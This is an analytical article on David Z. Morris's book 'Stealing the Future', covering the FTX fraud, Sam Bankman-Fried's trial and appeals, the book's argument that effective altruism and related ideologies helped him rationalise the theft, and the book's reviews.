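# David Z. Morris's "Stealing the Future": its argument about FTX, effective altruism and techno-utopianism, and its reception

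## The FTX collapse and the making of the book, 2022 to 2025

*Stealing the Future*, a book by the journalist David Z. Morris, is about the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the beliefs of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Morris argues that effective altruism and some related schools of thought helped Bankman-Fried justify taking his customers' money, and that the same ideas still guide powerful people in the technology industry. Repeater Books published the book on 11 November 2025, three years to the day after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Some listings give the year as 2024, which cannot be right because Morris was still pitching the book to agents and publishers in May 2024, as he told readers of his newsletter, *Dark Markets*, in *The Five Revelations of Sam Bankman-Fried* (Morris, 2024).

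Morris had covered Tesla and other technology companies as a staff writer at Fortune and had written for The Atlantic, Slate and Aeon. When FTX fell, he was a columnist at CoinDesk, the cryptocurrency news site whose reporting set off the collapse. In its description of the book, Repeater counts him among the CoinDesk team that "exposed and brought down" Bankman-Fried. Morris was more modest, telling his newsletter's readers that he had been writing about cryptocurrency and fraudsters for years but "barely cared" about Bankman-Fried before the collapse.

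### How the money left FTX

The fullest official account of the fraud is Judge Barrington Parker's (2026) opinion in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, in which the federal appeals court in New York reviewed the trial evidence and upheld the conviction. Because a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried, the court read the evidence in the light most favourable to the government, but Parker remarked that Bankman-Fried did not meaningfully contest most of it.

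Bankman-Fried controlled two companies. Alameda Research, which he founded in 2017, was a cryptocurrency hedge fund and trading firm. FTX, which followed in 2019, was a platform where customers deposited money and traded digital coins such as Bitcoin. By 2022 those customers were trading $10 billion to $15 billion a day. Alameda was FTX's largest customer and also its main market maker, which meant it was always ready to buy and sell so that other customers had someone to trade with. In return, FTX gave Alameda a large line of credit and let its account run below zero.

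So Alameda had a legitimate reason to borrow on FTX, and the fraud grew out of that arrangement. Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer and an old friend of Bankman-Fried, testified that the two of them built "special privileges" for Alameda into the exchange's code. These let Alameda withdraw as much as it liked, on a credit line that reached $65 billion. Wang also testified that some of the money customers thought they were depositing with FTX went into Alameda's bank account. Meanwhile, Bankman-Fried was assuring the public that customers' funds were safe and that FTX did not invest them. Customers' money paid for investments, political contributions, real estate and Alameda's losses.

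In 2022 cryptocurrency prices crashed. Alameda's net asset value (what it owned minus what it owed) fell from above $40 billion in late 2021 to around $10 billion by June 2022, and its lenders wanted some of their loans back. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay them with FTX customers' money. She said he also had her send one lender a false balance sheet to make Alameda look richer than it was. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, recalled that Bankman-Fried was "unsurprised" on learning that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from the exchange. But Bankman-Fried told the jury that he first learned of an $8 billion hole in Alameda's account in October 2022 and was surprised by it.

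On 2 November 2022 CoinDesk published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. According to Fortune (2024), it seemed to show that Alameda relied far too heavily on FTT, a token FTX had created. If people lost confidence in FTX, the token would fall in value, and so would Alameda's assets. Customers began to withdraw their money, and within days the withdrawals had drained the value of Alameda's FTX-linked coins. Bankman-Fried posted that "FTX is fine. Assets are fine", but later deleted the post. FTX could not meet the withdrawals, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy under a new chief executive.

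### The sentence, the sums and the appeals

Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried in December 2022. After a four-week trial, a jury convicted him in November 2023 on all seven counts, two of wire fraud and five of conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion.

That last figure seems to be the source of the claim in Repeater's description of the book that Bankman-Fried went to prison "for stealing $11 billion". In *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which prosecuted him, put the sum stolen from customers at over $8 billion. Prosecutors reached their total by adding $1.72 billion that FTX had raised from investors on false pretences and $1.3 billion that Alameda owed its lenders, the Colorado broadcaster KRDO reported. "$11 billion"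 is therefore a fair figure for the proceeds of all the frauds together, but about $3 billion too high for customers' deposits alone.

The bankruptcy estate has since recovered a great deal, so neither number measures the victims' final losses. According to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026), the estate listed cumulative payments of 105% on the customer claims it had allowed. Those claims were valued at dollar prices from the day of the bankruptcy filing, near the bottom of the market, so a customer who had held Bitcoin was repaid in dollars and missed the later rise. The estate was also still disputing some claims.

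Bankman-Fried built much of his appeal on this recovery. He said he had believed all along that Alameda was worth more than it owed and that everyone would get their money back. The appeals court answered that this made no difference. Parker, drawing on a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, explained that fraud is complete once someone obtains another person's money by deceit, and that "no amount of honest belief" that the victim will come out ahead excuses the lie. The jury had to decide whether Bankman-Fried knowingly deceived people, but not why he did it or whether some theory of doing good had persuaded him that the risk was worth taking. A reader can therefore accept the verdict and still reject Morris's explanation of the crime.

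The appeal failed on 12 June 2026. A separate request for a new trial had already failed. Bankman-Fried had made it in February without lawyers, citing witnesses he called new, and his mother sent the papers to the court, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried Asks for New Trial on FTX Fraud Charges* (2026). He then tried to withdraw the request, saying Kaplan would not be fair. Kaplan refused and on 28 April denied the motion "with prejudice", which bars Bankman-Fried from filing a similar one, according to DL News' *Judge dismisses SBF 'facts,' new trial request in scathing order*. Kaplan wrote that none of the witnesses was newly discovered.

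Bankman-Fried had two routes left after losing his appeal. He applied for a presidential pardon that same week, as ABC News noted in *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). On 10 September he petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a case of this kind and whether the forfeiture is an unconstitutional fine. The government had until 16 November to respond, and in late October the docket listed no date for deciding whether to hear the case. He still maintains his innocence. In an October interview with The Economist, cited by EconoTimes, he called the collapse "a run on the bank".

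### The ideas around Bankman-Fried

Morris's explanation of the crime draws on several movements that overlap in their members and their money but do not hold the same views.

Utilitarianism, the oldest of them, is the ethical theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill made it famous. On this view a lie or a theft is wrong because of its consequences, and critics have long objected that the theory would justify either if the consequences were good enough. Many utilitarians reply that a person who tries to live by such exceptions will nearly always do harm, so firm rules against lying and stealing serve everyone better.

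Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, dating from around 2010, that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. An effective altruist might compare charities by how many lives each saves per thousand dollars and give to the best one, even if it works on the other side of the world. The movement has drawn heavily on utilitarian philosophers, though its members need not be utilitarians. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, is one of its founders. In 2012 he had lunch with Bankman-Fried, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and suggested that he could do more good by taking a highly paid job and donating much of his income. Bankman-Fried went to work for the trading firm Jane Street.

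Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Its supporters reason that people not yet born could vastly outnumber those alive now, so even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction might outweigh large benefits today. Many effective altruists adopted this view. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which FTX paid for and leading effective altruists advised, gave money to longtermist causes.

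The rationalist movement grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's online writings about how to reason better and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Like many effective altruists, rationalists tend to put probabilities on uncertain things and worry about AI. Morris sees these movements as resting on an older belief, which he calls techno-utopianism, that history is heading towards a future perfected by technology.

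### From a column to a book

Morris first made his charge with little of this intellectual history in view. On 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, CoinDesk ran his column *FTX's Collapse Was a Crime, Not an Accident*, which criticized the press as much as Bankman-Fried. Morris thought newspapers, above all the New York Times, were covering a theft as if it were bad management. A year later, Bankman-Fried gave the jury more or less the account Morris had complained about, testifying that his biggest mistake was that FTX had no dedicated risk management team. The jury did not believe him. Morris was right that the collapse was a crime, and he had said so before Bankman-Fried was arrested.

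In December 2022 Morris began reading the philosophical work of Bankman-Fried's mother, the Stanford law professor Barbara Fried, starting with "Beyond Blame", a short treatise on determinism and criminal justice. In October 2023 he attended Bankman-Fried's trial. During its first weeks he was also reading *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's new book about Bankman-Fried, which made him angry. Lewis, the author of several bestsellers about finance, had been given close access to Bankman-Fried. Morris later called *Going Infinite* "the single largest culprit" in obscuring the crime because, in his reading, it presents Bankman-Fried as an innocent boy who made a few innocent mistakes.

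Yet Morris relies heavily on Lewis for evidence. Lewis reported that Bankman-Fried treated colleagues at Jane Street so aggressively that his bosses reprimanded him, and that he had taught himself to simulate normal emotional responses. From these stories Morris concluded that Bankman-Fried showed signs of being a sociopath, a person without a moral conscience. He thought Bankman-Fried's testimony and Judge Kaplan's remarks at sentencing supported this. But Morris is a journalist, and neither his judgement of Bankman-Fried's character nor the judge's remarks amount to a diagnosis.

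By May 2024, Morris had expanded his criticism of the press into a theory about a whole class of people. In a newsletter post that month, he listed five "revelations" that had changed his understanding of the case. One was Bankman-Fried's supposed sociopathy. The other four concerned the people around him, and the evidence for them varies considerably in strength.

For the parents, Morris relied mainly on a civil suit that the FTX bankruptcy estate filed in September 2023. According to the suit, Barbara Fried and her husband, Joe Bankman, received a $16 million mansion and a $10 million gift from FTX, and Bankman pressed for a $1 million salary in emails. In other emails, as Morris reads them, Fried seems to advise her son on hiding the source of political donations. Morris headed this part of the post "SBF's Parents Were Accomplices … or Worse", a heading that goes well beyond what a plaintiff's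 filing can establish. Neither parent was among the four defendants named besides Bankman-Fried in the criminal case. Morris also claimed that Fried's utilitarianism helped her son to rationalise what he did, and this claim matters more for the later book.

Morris had an easier case to make about the investors. Sequoia Capital, a leading venture capital firm, had commissioned an admiring profile of Bankman-Fried for its website and deleted it within days of the collapse. Morris wrote that FTX's backers had handed over billions without doing proper checks or asking for board seats, which he called practical complicity. The investors may have been careless, but they were also victims in law, because prosecutors showed that Bankman-Fried had given them false figures.

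The charge against the lawyers is the weakest of the five. It comes from a class action that FTX creditors brought in February 2024 against Sullivan & Cromwell, the firm that advised FTX before the collapse and then handled its bankruptcy. The creditors alleged that the firm's lawyers had known of Alameda's back door into customer funds, and Morris understood them to suggest that the firm kept quiet in the hope of future fees. In his heading, Morris states as fact that the firm "Was Complicit". The criminal trial gives some reason for caution about how much lawyers knew. Bankman-Fried conceded there that he had not told the lawyers who structured his loans from Alameda that the money came from FTX's customers, though Parker did not say which firm those lawyers worked for.

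The remaining revelation was that leaders of effective altruism had received warnings about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019 and raised no alarm. Morris gave two accounts of what Bankman-Fried believed, and they are hard to reconcile. He called effective altruism "the perfect cover" for a quest for personal power and glory, which implies that Bankman-Fried only pretended to believe in it and would have stolen without it. But Morris also supposed that a man with no moral intuitions of his own must have found the mathematical arguments of effective altruists entrancing and reassuring, in which case the ideas partly influenced what he did. Morris tried to reconcile the two by adding that Bankman-Fried may not have been entirely aware of his own goal. This is possible, since people do deceive themselves with principles they half believe, but the post contains no evidence that would distinguish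 self-deception from pretence.

Morris then published draft chapters in the newsletter. He warned readers that they contained errors and differed from the finished book, so they are a better guide to his reasoning than to his final wording. By the time Repeater was selling the book, the emphasis had shifted to ideology. The publisher's description of *Stealing the Future* opens with the question of when a philosophy becomes a conspiracy. It extends the list of suspect ideologies beyond effective altruism to include transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Repeater writes that these ideologies "helped cloak" the fraud.

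## The book's argument: how ideas about doing good led to fraud

Early in *Stealing the Future*, Morris describes the book as "not a work of journalism, but of forensic philosophy". Like a forensic accountant, he works backwards from the missing money, but he traces it to the beliefs of the man who took it. The passage, which KHIT Blog's *Easy Money + Gilded Rage = Stealing the Future* (2025) reproduces from pages 8 and 9 of the finished book, also contains his definition of techno-utopianism. He writes that effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism stand for something older, "a historical teleology". A teleology explains things by the end they are heading for, and someone who holds this one may come to judge present acts by whether they bring the perfected future closer.

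Morris argues that effective altruism helped Bankman-Fried rise by charming the public, that its biases helped him "rationalize his crimes", and that its "superficial logics" gave him the blind spots that brought him down. One of these claims could be true without the others. For example, effective altruism could have improved Bankman-Fried's public image without persuading him. The claim about rationalising needs the most argument, and Morris worked it out in newsletter drafts, above all in a draft of what became chapter 2. His argument has roughly six steps, though he does not number them.

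### 1. Helping becomes a matter of amounts

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a pond where a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that they should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer's premise, quoted in Neri's *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*, is that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. On this premise, distance makes no difference, so we owe the same help to a child dying on the other side of the world.

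In *"Earn to Give" and the Ethics of Mediocrity*, the draft of chapter 2, Morris calls this story "subtly financialized". The ruined clothes have a price. If the same sum would save a distant child, a person can weigh every purchase against a life. Nobody can save everyone, so donors will want to know where their money saves the most lives. They then need a common unit for comparing different kinds of help.

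Morris thinks effective altruists' focus on measurement led "inexorably" from Singer's pond thought experiment to the idea of earning to give. That is too strong, because Singer's premise is about what people should give up themselves and doesn't justify giving up what belongs to somebody else.

### 2. Wealth becomes a virtue

MacAskill's advice to Bankman-Fried was roughly that if money saves lives at some known rate, a person who earns more can save more lives. In the same draft, Morris calls the advice "intuitively perverse" because it steers altruistic people away from teaching or medicine and into finance. But it suited Bankman-Fried, who told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2021 that he had once asked animal welfare groups whether they would prefer his time or his money. They wanted the money, and told him he was not very good at leafleting.

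Earning to give also changed how much money was enough. On FTX's podcast in 2020, Bankman-Fried said that each extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, but that a donor has the needs of seven billion people to consider, so for a donor "More is always better". This reasoning removes a common reason for caution. Most people would not stake their house on a coin toss for two houses, because the second house would mean less to them than the first. Someone who plans to give everything away, and who thinks a second fortune would do as much good as the first, no longer has that reason to refuse.

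In Morris's view, effective altruists left "studiously unasked" the question of why Bankman-Fried or any other individual should gather and hand out all this money when democratic governments exist to make such decisions. The question is fair, but it applies equally to billionaires who earned their money honestly.

Morris also sees earning to give as a hedge against the fear of being mediocre. A doctor or a campaigner can fail at the job, but a donor who spreads money over many projects is never responsible for any one of them, much like an investor with a diversified portfolio.

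Some of the money went to building the movement itself. Morris counts $36.5 million in gifts to effective altruist organisations by mid-2022, several of them led by MacAskill. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, gives figures that add up to nearly the same total. It reports that the FTX Future Fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and about $7 million to fellowships, prizes and the like. Beck (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves*, a review of the finished book for Lawfare, gives a slightly lower figure, $33 million for groups connected to MacAskill, out of $160 million the fund gave in 2022. By Beck's figures, about a fifth of the fund's giving that year went to the movement's own institutions.

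### 3. Leverage becomes the ideal

Effective altruists look for ways to do a lot of good with a little money, and their usual example is the cheap bed net that protects a child from malaria. Bankman-Fried thought in the same terms. In a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler), he said he was funding a group that lobbied Washington for spending on pandemic preparedness, because a dollar used that way could "turn into way more than that". He disclosed that his brother was heavily involved in the group.

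In finance, leverage means investing borrowed money. A trader who has $100 and borrows another $900 will double her money if the investment rises by 10%. If it falls by 10%, she will have nothing left, whereas a trader who had not borrowed would still have $90. Morris thinks effective altruists adopted the ideal of leverage from finance without paying much attention to the risk of losing everything. He describes the collapse of FTX as "the world's biggest margin call". A margin call is a lender's demand for more cash when a leveraged trade loses money.

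This part of the argument depends a good deal on a word with two meanings. Buying a bed net doesn't require borrowing, and a charity that backs a bad project loses only what it spent. FTX's customers also weren't ordinary lenders, given what Bankman-Fried had promised them about their deposits. Morris makes the point better elsewhere in the draft, when he writes that Bankman-Fried "Gave money he hadn't Earned".

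Morris is more persuasive about trust. Anyone who wants to use other people's money has to convince them that it will achieve what was promised. Borrowers can point to their credit records. He suggests that experimental evidence served a similar purpose in the early years of effective altruism, because donors could check trials to see whether a programme worked.

### 4. Argument takes the place of evidence

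Nobody can run a trial on preventing human extinction. Morris argues that as effective altruists turned to the risks from asteroids and artificial intelligence, they had less and less evidence to offer donors, so they relied on argument instead and became more strident to compensate.

His main example is the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. He traces it to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 imagined a superintelligent machine whose top goal is to make paperclips and which turns every atom on Earth, including those in people, into paperclips. Morris thinks this owed more to science fiction than to any analysis of how AI would develop. He added that AI still did not exist "in any meaningful sense", which now looks wrong. But his point about evidence still holds, because a donor who wanted to reduce this danger in 2022 could not look up how many lives the previous year's grants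 had saved.

Bankman-Fried's own priorities only partly fit this step. When Cowen asked where he would give his next million dollars, he chose pandemic preparedness because the world had handled COVID so badly, which is a fairly ordinary kind of evidence.

Morris brings the rationalists into his argument through the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian non-profit that has run workshops on overcoming cognitive bias since 2012. He describes four-day courses costing $3,900 per person, held in spartan conditions, and CFAR's close ties to Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He objects that the training was never neutral because, in his reading, Yudkowsky wanted people to reason better so that they would come to share his fear of AI.

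FTX gave CFAR $5 million. At the trial, according to Morris, the accounting professor Peter Easton showed that customers' deposits had paid for some or all of the FTX companies' large donations. In May 2024, FTX sued to recover money from CFAR and Lightcone Infrastructure, another rationalist organisation, according to the court docket, PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). Bankruptcy law allows such claims even against recipients who knew nothing of a fraud, so the suit does not show that CFAR did anything wrong.

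Money also flowed the other way. Morris writes that Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who helped set up two institutes concerned with extinction risk, lent at least $110 million to get Alameda started. The loans and gifts are evidence that these people knew and supported one another. They are weaker evidence of what Bankman-Fried learned from the rationalists, which Morris infers mostly from their similar outlooks.

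### 5. Guesses become probabilities

Since Frank Knight in 1921, economists have distinguished risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where there are no known odds or past cases to go on, as with whether AI will destroy humanity this century. In *FTX and Effective Altruism*, a collection of excerpts from his drafts, Morris insists that for truly uncertain things there is "no such thing as a numerical 'probability'". He compares the numbers people give for them to totems, and thinks them more dangerous than a primitive ritual because they imply a precision that isn't there. One of his examples is Bankman-Fried's estimate that he had a 5% chance of becoming president of the United States.

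Bankman-Fried would not have denied thinking like this. He told Cowen that a utilitarian ends up putting a number on everything and deciding "which number is the biggest".

The danger is greatest when the stakes are enormous. Suppose a project might prevent an extinction that would cost a trillion future lives. Its expected value is a million lives if it has a one-in-a-million chance of working, but only a thousand if the chance is one in a billion. A donor has no data for choosing between these two guesses, yet the first would make the project look better than almost any hospital.

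Many statisticians and philosophers would still reject Morris's claim as he states it. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of confidence, and anyone who funds a project or declines to has acted on such a judgement, even if they never wrote it down. Bankman-Fried also conceded to Cowen that one can never be sure of having calculated correctly. Morris could rely on the weaker claim that such estimates are too fragile to bet heavily on. He is also inconsistent about the stronger claim. In the same excerpts, he scolds Bankman-Fried for being certain that there is no God and praises Pascal's "careful risk-assessment" on the question, although Pascal's wager is itself an expected-value argument about something whose probability nobody can measure.

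### A worked example: the bet on two Earths

Cowen's interview, recorded on 6 January 2022, also contains the exchange that people now quote most often against Bankman-Fried. Cowen asked whether a follower of Bentham should be risk-neutral about social welfare, so that only the expected value of a gamble matters and not the spread of its outcomes. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance to "double the Earth out somewhere else" and a 49% chance that "it all disappears". He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing.

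Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths would not interact, since otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway. He also wondered how anyone would know that these were the real odds. Then he agreed to "take the pure hypothetical". He never explicitly said that he would play, but he did not object when Cowen concluded that he would keep going. When Cowen suggested that this would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might also end in "an enormously valuable existence".

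Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02. After *n* rounds the expected value is 1.02ⁿ times the starting amount, while the chance that anything is left is 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds played | Earths if every round is won | Chance that anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00014% | 1.49 |

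After ten rounds the average outcome has grown by 22%, but in about 839 cases out of 840 nothing is left. The average keeps rising only because the rare winner has so many Earths. Someone who cares only about expected value never has a reason to stop, since each round adds 2% to it, and if they never stop, they are certain to lose everything eventually.

Cowen was alluding to the St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin game with infinite expected winnings that nobody would pay much to enter. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli answered that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot of it. This does not help Bankman-Fried, because he was counting well-being itself, and a second Earth full of happy people counts for as much as the first. The player in Cowen's game must also stake everything in every round, while a gambler with the same odds on money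 could bet 2% of it each time and probably do well in the long run.

The caveat about the odds matters more than Bankman-Fried acknowledged. If the true chance of winning were 49% instead of 51%, the expected value after ten rounds would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, of the starting value, and the bet would be bad even by his own standard. Two percentage points is a tiny error for the kind of guess Morris complains about.

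At the sentencing, Judge Kaplan described Bankman-Fried as willing to "flip a coin" on whether life on earth would continue. In *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, Cowen (2024) put a reporter's post of that remark next to the interview passage. But in the same post, Kaplan also makes the plainer point that the customers' funds "were not his to use".

A willingness to take such bets does not justify taking other people's money to make them. Bankman-Fried would also have had to believe that his customers' ownership mattered only for its consequences, and that taking their deposits had better expected consequences than leaving them alone, even after accounting for ruined customers, a prison sentence and the damage to every cause he supported. A strict, risk-neutral utilitarian could accept the first belief and still find the second absurd.

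### 6. Customers' money becomes a means

Morris fills this gap with an idea he credits to the investor Nic Carter. In his newsletter essay *What is TESCREALism?*, he traces the whole affair to a breach of the rule, which he calls Kantian and Christian, against "instrumentalizing human beings". Kant held that we must never treat people merely as a means to our own ends. A customer who deposited money with FTX had not agreed to pay for Bankman-Fried's political donations or investments, however much good he hoped to do with them.

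Morris thinks longtermism makes this kind of use easier to excuse. He cites a paper MacAskill co-wrote, which says that in evaluating actions we can often, "in the first instance", ignore effects within the first hundred or even thousand years. By that standard, the losses of FTX's customers could be ignored, because they all fell within that period. Morris also quotes Bostrom's remark that "a giant massacre for man" could be a small misstep for mankind if it left our long-term future intact, and calls this a "pro-massacre sentiment". That is unfair to Bostrom, who was comparing the size of catastrophes in that remark, not recommending one.

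Morris's case is better read as a claim that these ideas weakened restraints on stealing, since nothing in the earlier steps recommends it. A man who thinks that getting rich is virtuous, that no amount is enough, that nobody can check his results and that his own estimates are as good as evidence has few reasons left to hesitate. The writer Pinchbeck called these ideas "moral loopholes" when introducing an interview with Morris in *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism & the Ideology Behind FTX*.

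In the finished book, Morris concludes, with some care, that the ideas "helped" Bankman-Fried rationalise his crimes and that he was "perhaps uniquely vulnerable" to them. Beck considers Bankman-Fried's 20-minute speech at his sentencing the strongest evidence in the book. Morris takes the speech to show that Bankman-Fried still thinks his ends justified what he did. But by Beck's account, Bankman-Fried mainly repeated that FTX would have survived if nobody had leaked the balance sheet, so the connection to effective altruism depends on Morris's interpretation.

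### Barbara Fried's part

Morris believes Bankman-Fried absorbed much of this at home, long before he met MacAskill. In the draft of chapter 2, he points to long conversations about utilitarianism between Bankman-Fried and his mother, Barbara Fried. Bankman-Fried also agreed when Cowen described her as a famous consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results. Morris goes much further in his podcast, where he claims in introducing *Sins of the Mother*, an episode about Fried's philosophy, that her ethics "directly contributed" to her son's crimes.

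Her determinism, the view that causes beyond our control bring about everything we do, fits the argument less obviously than her utilitarianism does. In *The Faulty Moral Universe of Sam Bankman-Fried*, his CoinDesk column of 16 December, Morris (2022) took "Beyond Blame" to mean that nobody deserves moral criticism because free will is an illusion. He saw the same attitude in the testimony that Bankman-Fried had planned to give to Congress, in which he blamed a rival exchange's chief executive and FTX's bankruptcy lawyers, among others. In the TESCREALism essay, Morris connects determinism to longtermism, because longtermists have to assume that the future is predictable, and in a determinist's universe it seems to be.

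Neither connection is strong. The weather may be fully determined and still be impossible to forecast a month ahead. Even if nobody deserves blame, theft harms its victims, so a utilitarian has good reason to prevent it.

Fried also complained of prisons full of petty offenders and a failed war on drugs, in the passage reprinted in Daily Nous' *Would We Be Better Off Without Blame?* Boston Review's editors, who had published the essay, defended it after FTX's collapse as a criticism of mass incarceration. Morris wrote that she seemed to treat the nonexistence of free will as settled. But the philosopher George Sher, who disagreed with her in the same magazine, reported that she thought determinism likely to be true and acknowledged that her views were controversial.

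Bankman-Fried also sometimes talked as if he still believed in blame. He told Cowen that the world needed more founders who would think, "I'm not allowed to blame anyone else for failing." That view differs from his mother's rejection of blame, though he did not live up to it after November 2022.

### From FTX to OpenAI and the far right

Repeater, describing Morris's book for booksellers, claims that effective altruism and related ideas "lie at the heart of OpenAI" and are "center stage in the global rise of the far right". Morris had planned a book of this scope from the start. *The Boy Who Wasn't There*, his outline of the book from just after the trial, presents Bankman-Fried as a gambler who believed he could predict the future mathematically, and whose investors bet on his certainty. Morris thinks much of Silicon Valley now makes its money this way, by selling investors stories about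 the future. He blames the investor Peter Thiel above all, for encouraging venture capitalists to pour money into a company until it dominates its market.

Morris draws on the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru for the link to AI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and they argue that these ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. Morris sees FTX as a small model of that race. Bankman-Fried took customers' money to make long-term bets, and Morris says AI leaders similarly dismiss the harm their systems do now for the sake of a future they cannot predict. Beck notes that FTX also put $500 million of customers' money into the AI company Anthropic.

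Morris groups together people who want opposite things. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promises that AI will solve humanity's major problems, while Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone. Morris answers that both imagine AI as a kind of god and differ only over whether it will be benevolent. That may be true of their beliefs, but this difference matters a great deal for what they want governments and companies to do.

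Morris's evidence linking the rationalists to the far right consists mostly of funding and similar ideas. Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute early funding. Blake Masters, a protégé of Thiel's who ran for office and lost, once took as his motto "Your mind is software. Program it." Morris sees the same view of human beings among the rationalists. Torres and Gebru trace the whole bundle of ideologies back to the eugenics movement, though even Morris found part of that history "underexplored, and maybe strained". He also acknowledges in the draft of chapter 2 that Yudkowsky has disavowed the neoreactionaries, the far-right movement with which Morris associates Thiel.

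## Reviews of the book and tests of its causal claim, 2025 and 2026

*Stealing the Future* seems to have received only two substantial reviews in established publications, one in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, and one in The American Prospect, a left-leaning political magazine. The rest of its reception consists of publisher's endorsements, friendly interviews and a few reader comments.

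Beck, an editor at Lawfare, published the fuller review on 27 March 2026. He thinks Morris's thesis helps to explain how Bankman-Fried operated and how other technology executives think when they believe their companies are saving the world. But he concludes that Morris does not show effective altruism to have been the dominant influence, and writes that the argument lands "more as a shotgun blast than a precision strike". Morris gave up some of the precision of journalism to write philosophy, and Beck thinks he needed that precision to accuse so many prominent people. The accused include Bankman-Fried's parents, Stanford University, Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and the Zizians, a violent group that grew out of the rationalist movement.

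Beck slightly overstates Morris's claim. He objects to tying the crimes "solely" to effective altruism, but Morris writes in his opening pages that its biases "helped" Bankman-Fried rationalise them. Beck's objection still applies to this weaker claim, because Morris would have to show that Bankman-Fried relied on these ideas when he took the money.

In The American Prospect, Lowenstein (2025) reviewed the book together with Jacob Silverman's *Gilded Rage*, which is about Silicon Valley's turn to the right. Lowenstein found Morris's account of the fraud riveting, but was more interested in what it revealed about the pursuit of power. He compared Bankman-Fried to Lyndon Johnson, who convinced both segregationists and supporters of civil rights that he was secretly on their side. He argued that effective altruism is dangerous because anyone who persuades others that he can calculate the value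 of different futures no longer needs their consent. This is a reason to distrust effective altruism's ideas, but Lowenstein did not examine whether they changed what Bankman-Fried did.

Lowenstein's review is also the source of the book's best-known praise. On its page for the book, Penguin Random House quotes The American Prospect as calling it "Among the most important books of the year." But Lowenstein wrote those words about three books: Morris's, Silverman's and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, which is about OpenAI.

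The other endorsements on that page are promotional, not independent reviews. One is by Marc Hochstein, a former deputy editor-in-chief of CoinDesk, where Morris used to work. Hochstein is more careful than most endorsers. He writes that Bankman-Fried "used (and perhaps twisted)" the philosophies in question, and they deserve less of the blame if he did twist them.

Podcasters mostly adopted the book's own framing. The description of the New Books in Finance episode *David Morris, "Stealing The Future"* links effective altruism and related ideas to the global rise of the far right, as the publisher does. Seven readers had rated the book on Goodreads, with scores ranging from one star to five. Of the three who wrote reviews, one praised the research, one found the attacks on effective altruism repetitive and one thought the book tried to cover too much.

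### Did effective altruism lead Bankman-Fried to steal?

Beck's objection leaves three main possibilities. Effective altruism may have led Bankman-Fried to steal, it may have served as cover for a theft he committed for other reasons, or his character and the opportunities of the cryptocurrency boom may have been enough to lead to the theft without it. These can overlap, but different evidence would support each.

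The best evidence that the ideas caused the theft would be a message or conversation from that time in which Bankman-Fried defended using customers' deposits because of the good the money would do. Beck discusses no such evidence. Caroline Ellison's testimony probably comes closest. She told the jury that Bankman-Fried thought utilitarians had failed to justify rules against lying and stealing, and that the only rule that mattered to him was to maximize utility. She was also the source of the coin-flip remark that Judge Kaplan cited at the sentencing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

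He said these things privately, to a colleague he was also dating, so they were not just for show. They make it more likely that his philosophy weakened his objections to stealing. But both are general principles, and neither explains why he took the deposits when he did. Both are also utilitarian, and Morris himself traces Bankman-Fried's utilitarianism to his mother, so he could have held them without ever meeting an effective altruist.

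Beck thinks Morris's strongest evidence is Bankman-Fried's speech at his sentencing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bankman-Fried Tells Judge He's 'Sorry About What Happened'*, Bankman-Fried said, "They weren't selfish decisions, they were bad decisions." This fits Morris's view that Bankman-Fried still believed his aims had been good. But Bankman-Fried also said that the customers, employees and creditors who lost money mattered more than he did, and that he had thrown away what his staff had built, so Beck is too harsh when he contrasts the speech with remorse. Blockworks' *Given one more chance to defend himself, SBF blew it* called the speech incoherent. In any case, a defendant who wants a shorter sentence and plans to appeal has good reason to say that he meant well and to admit no crime.

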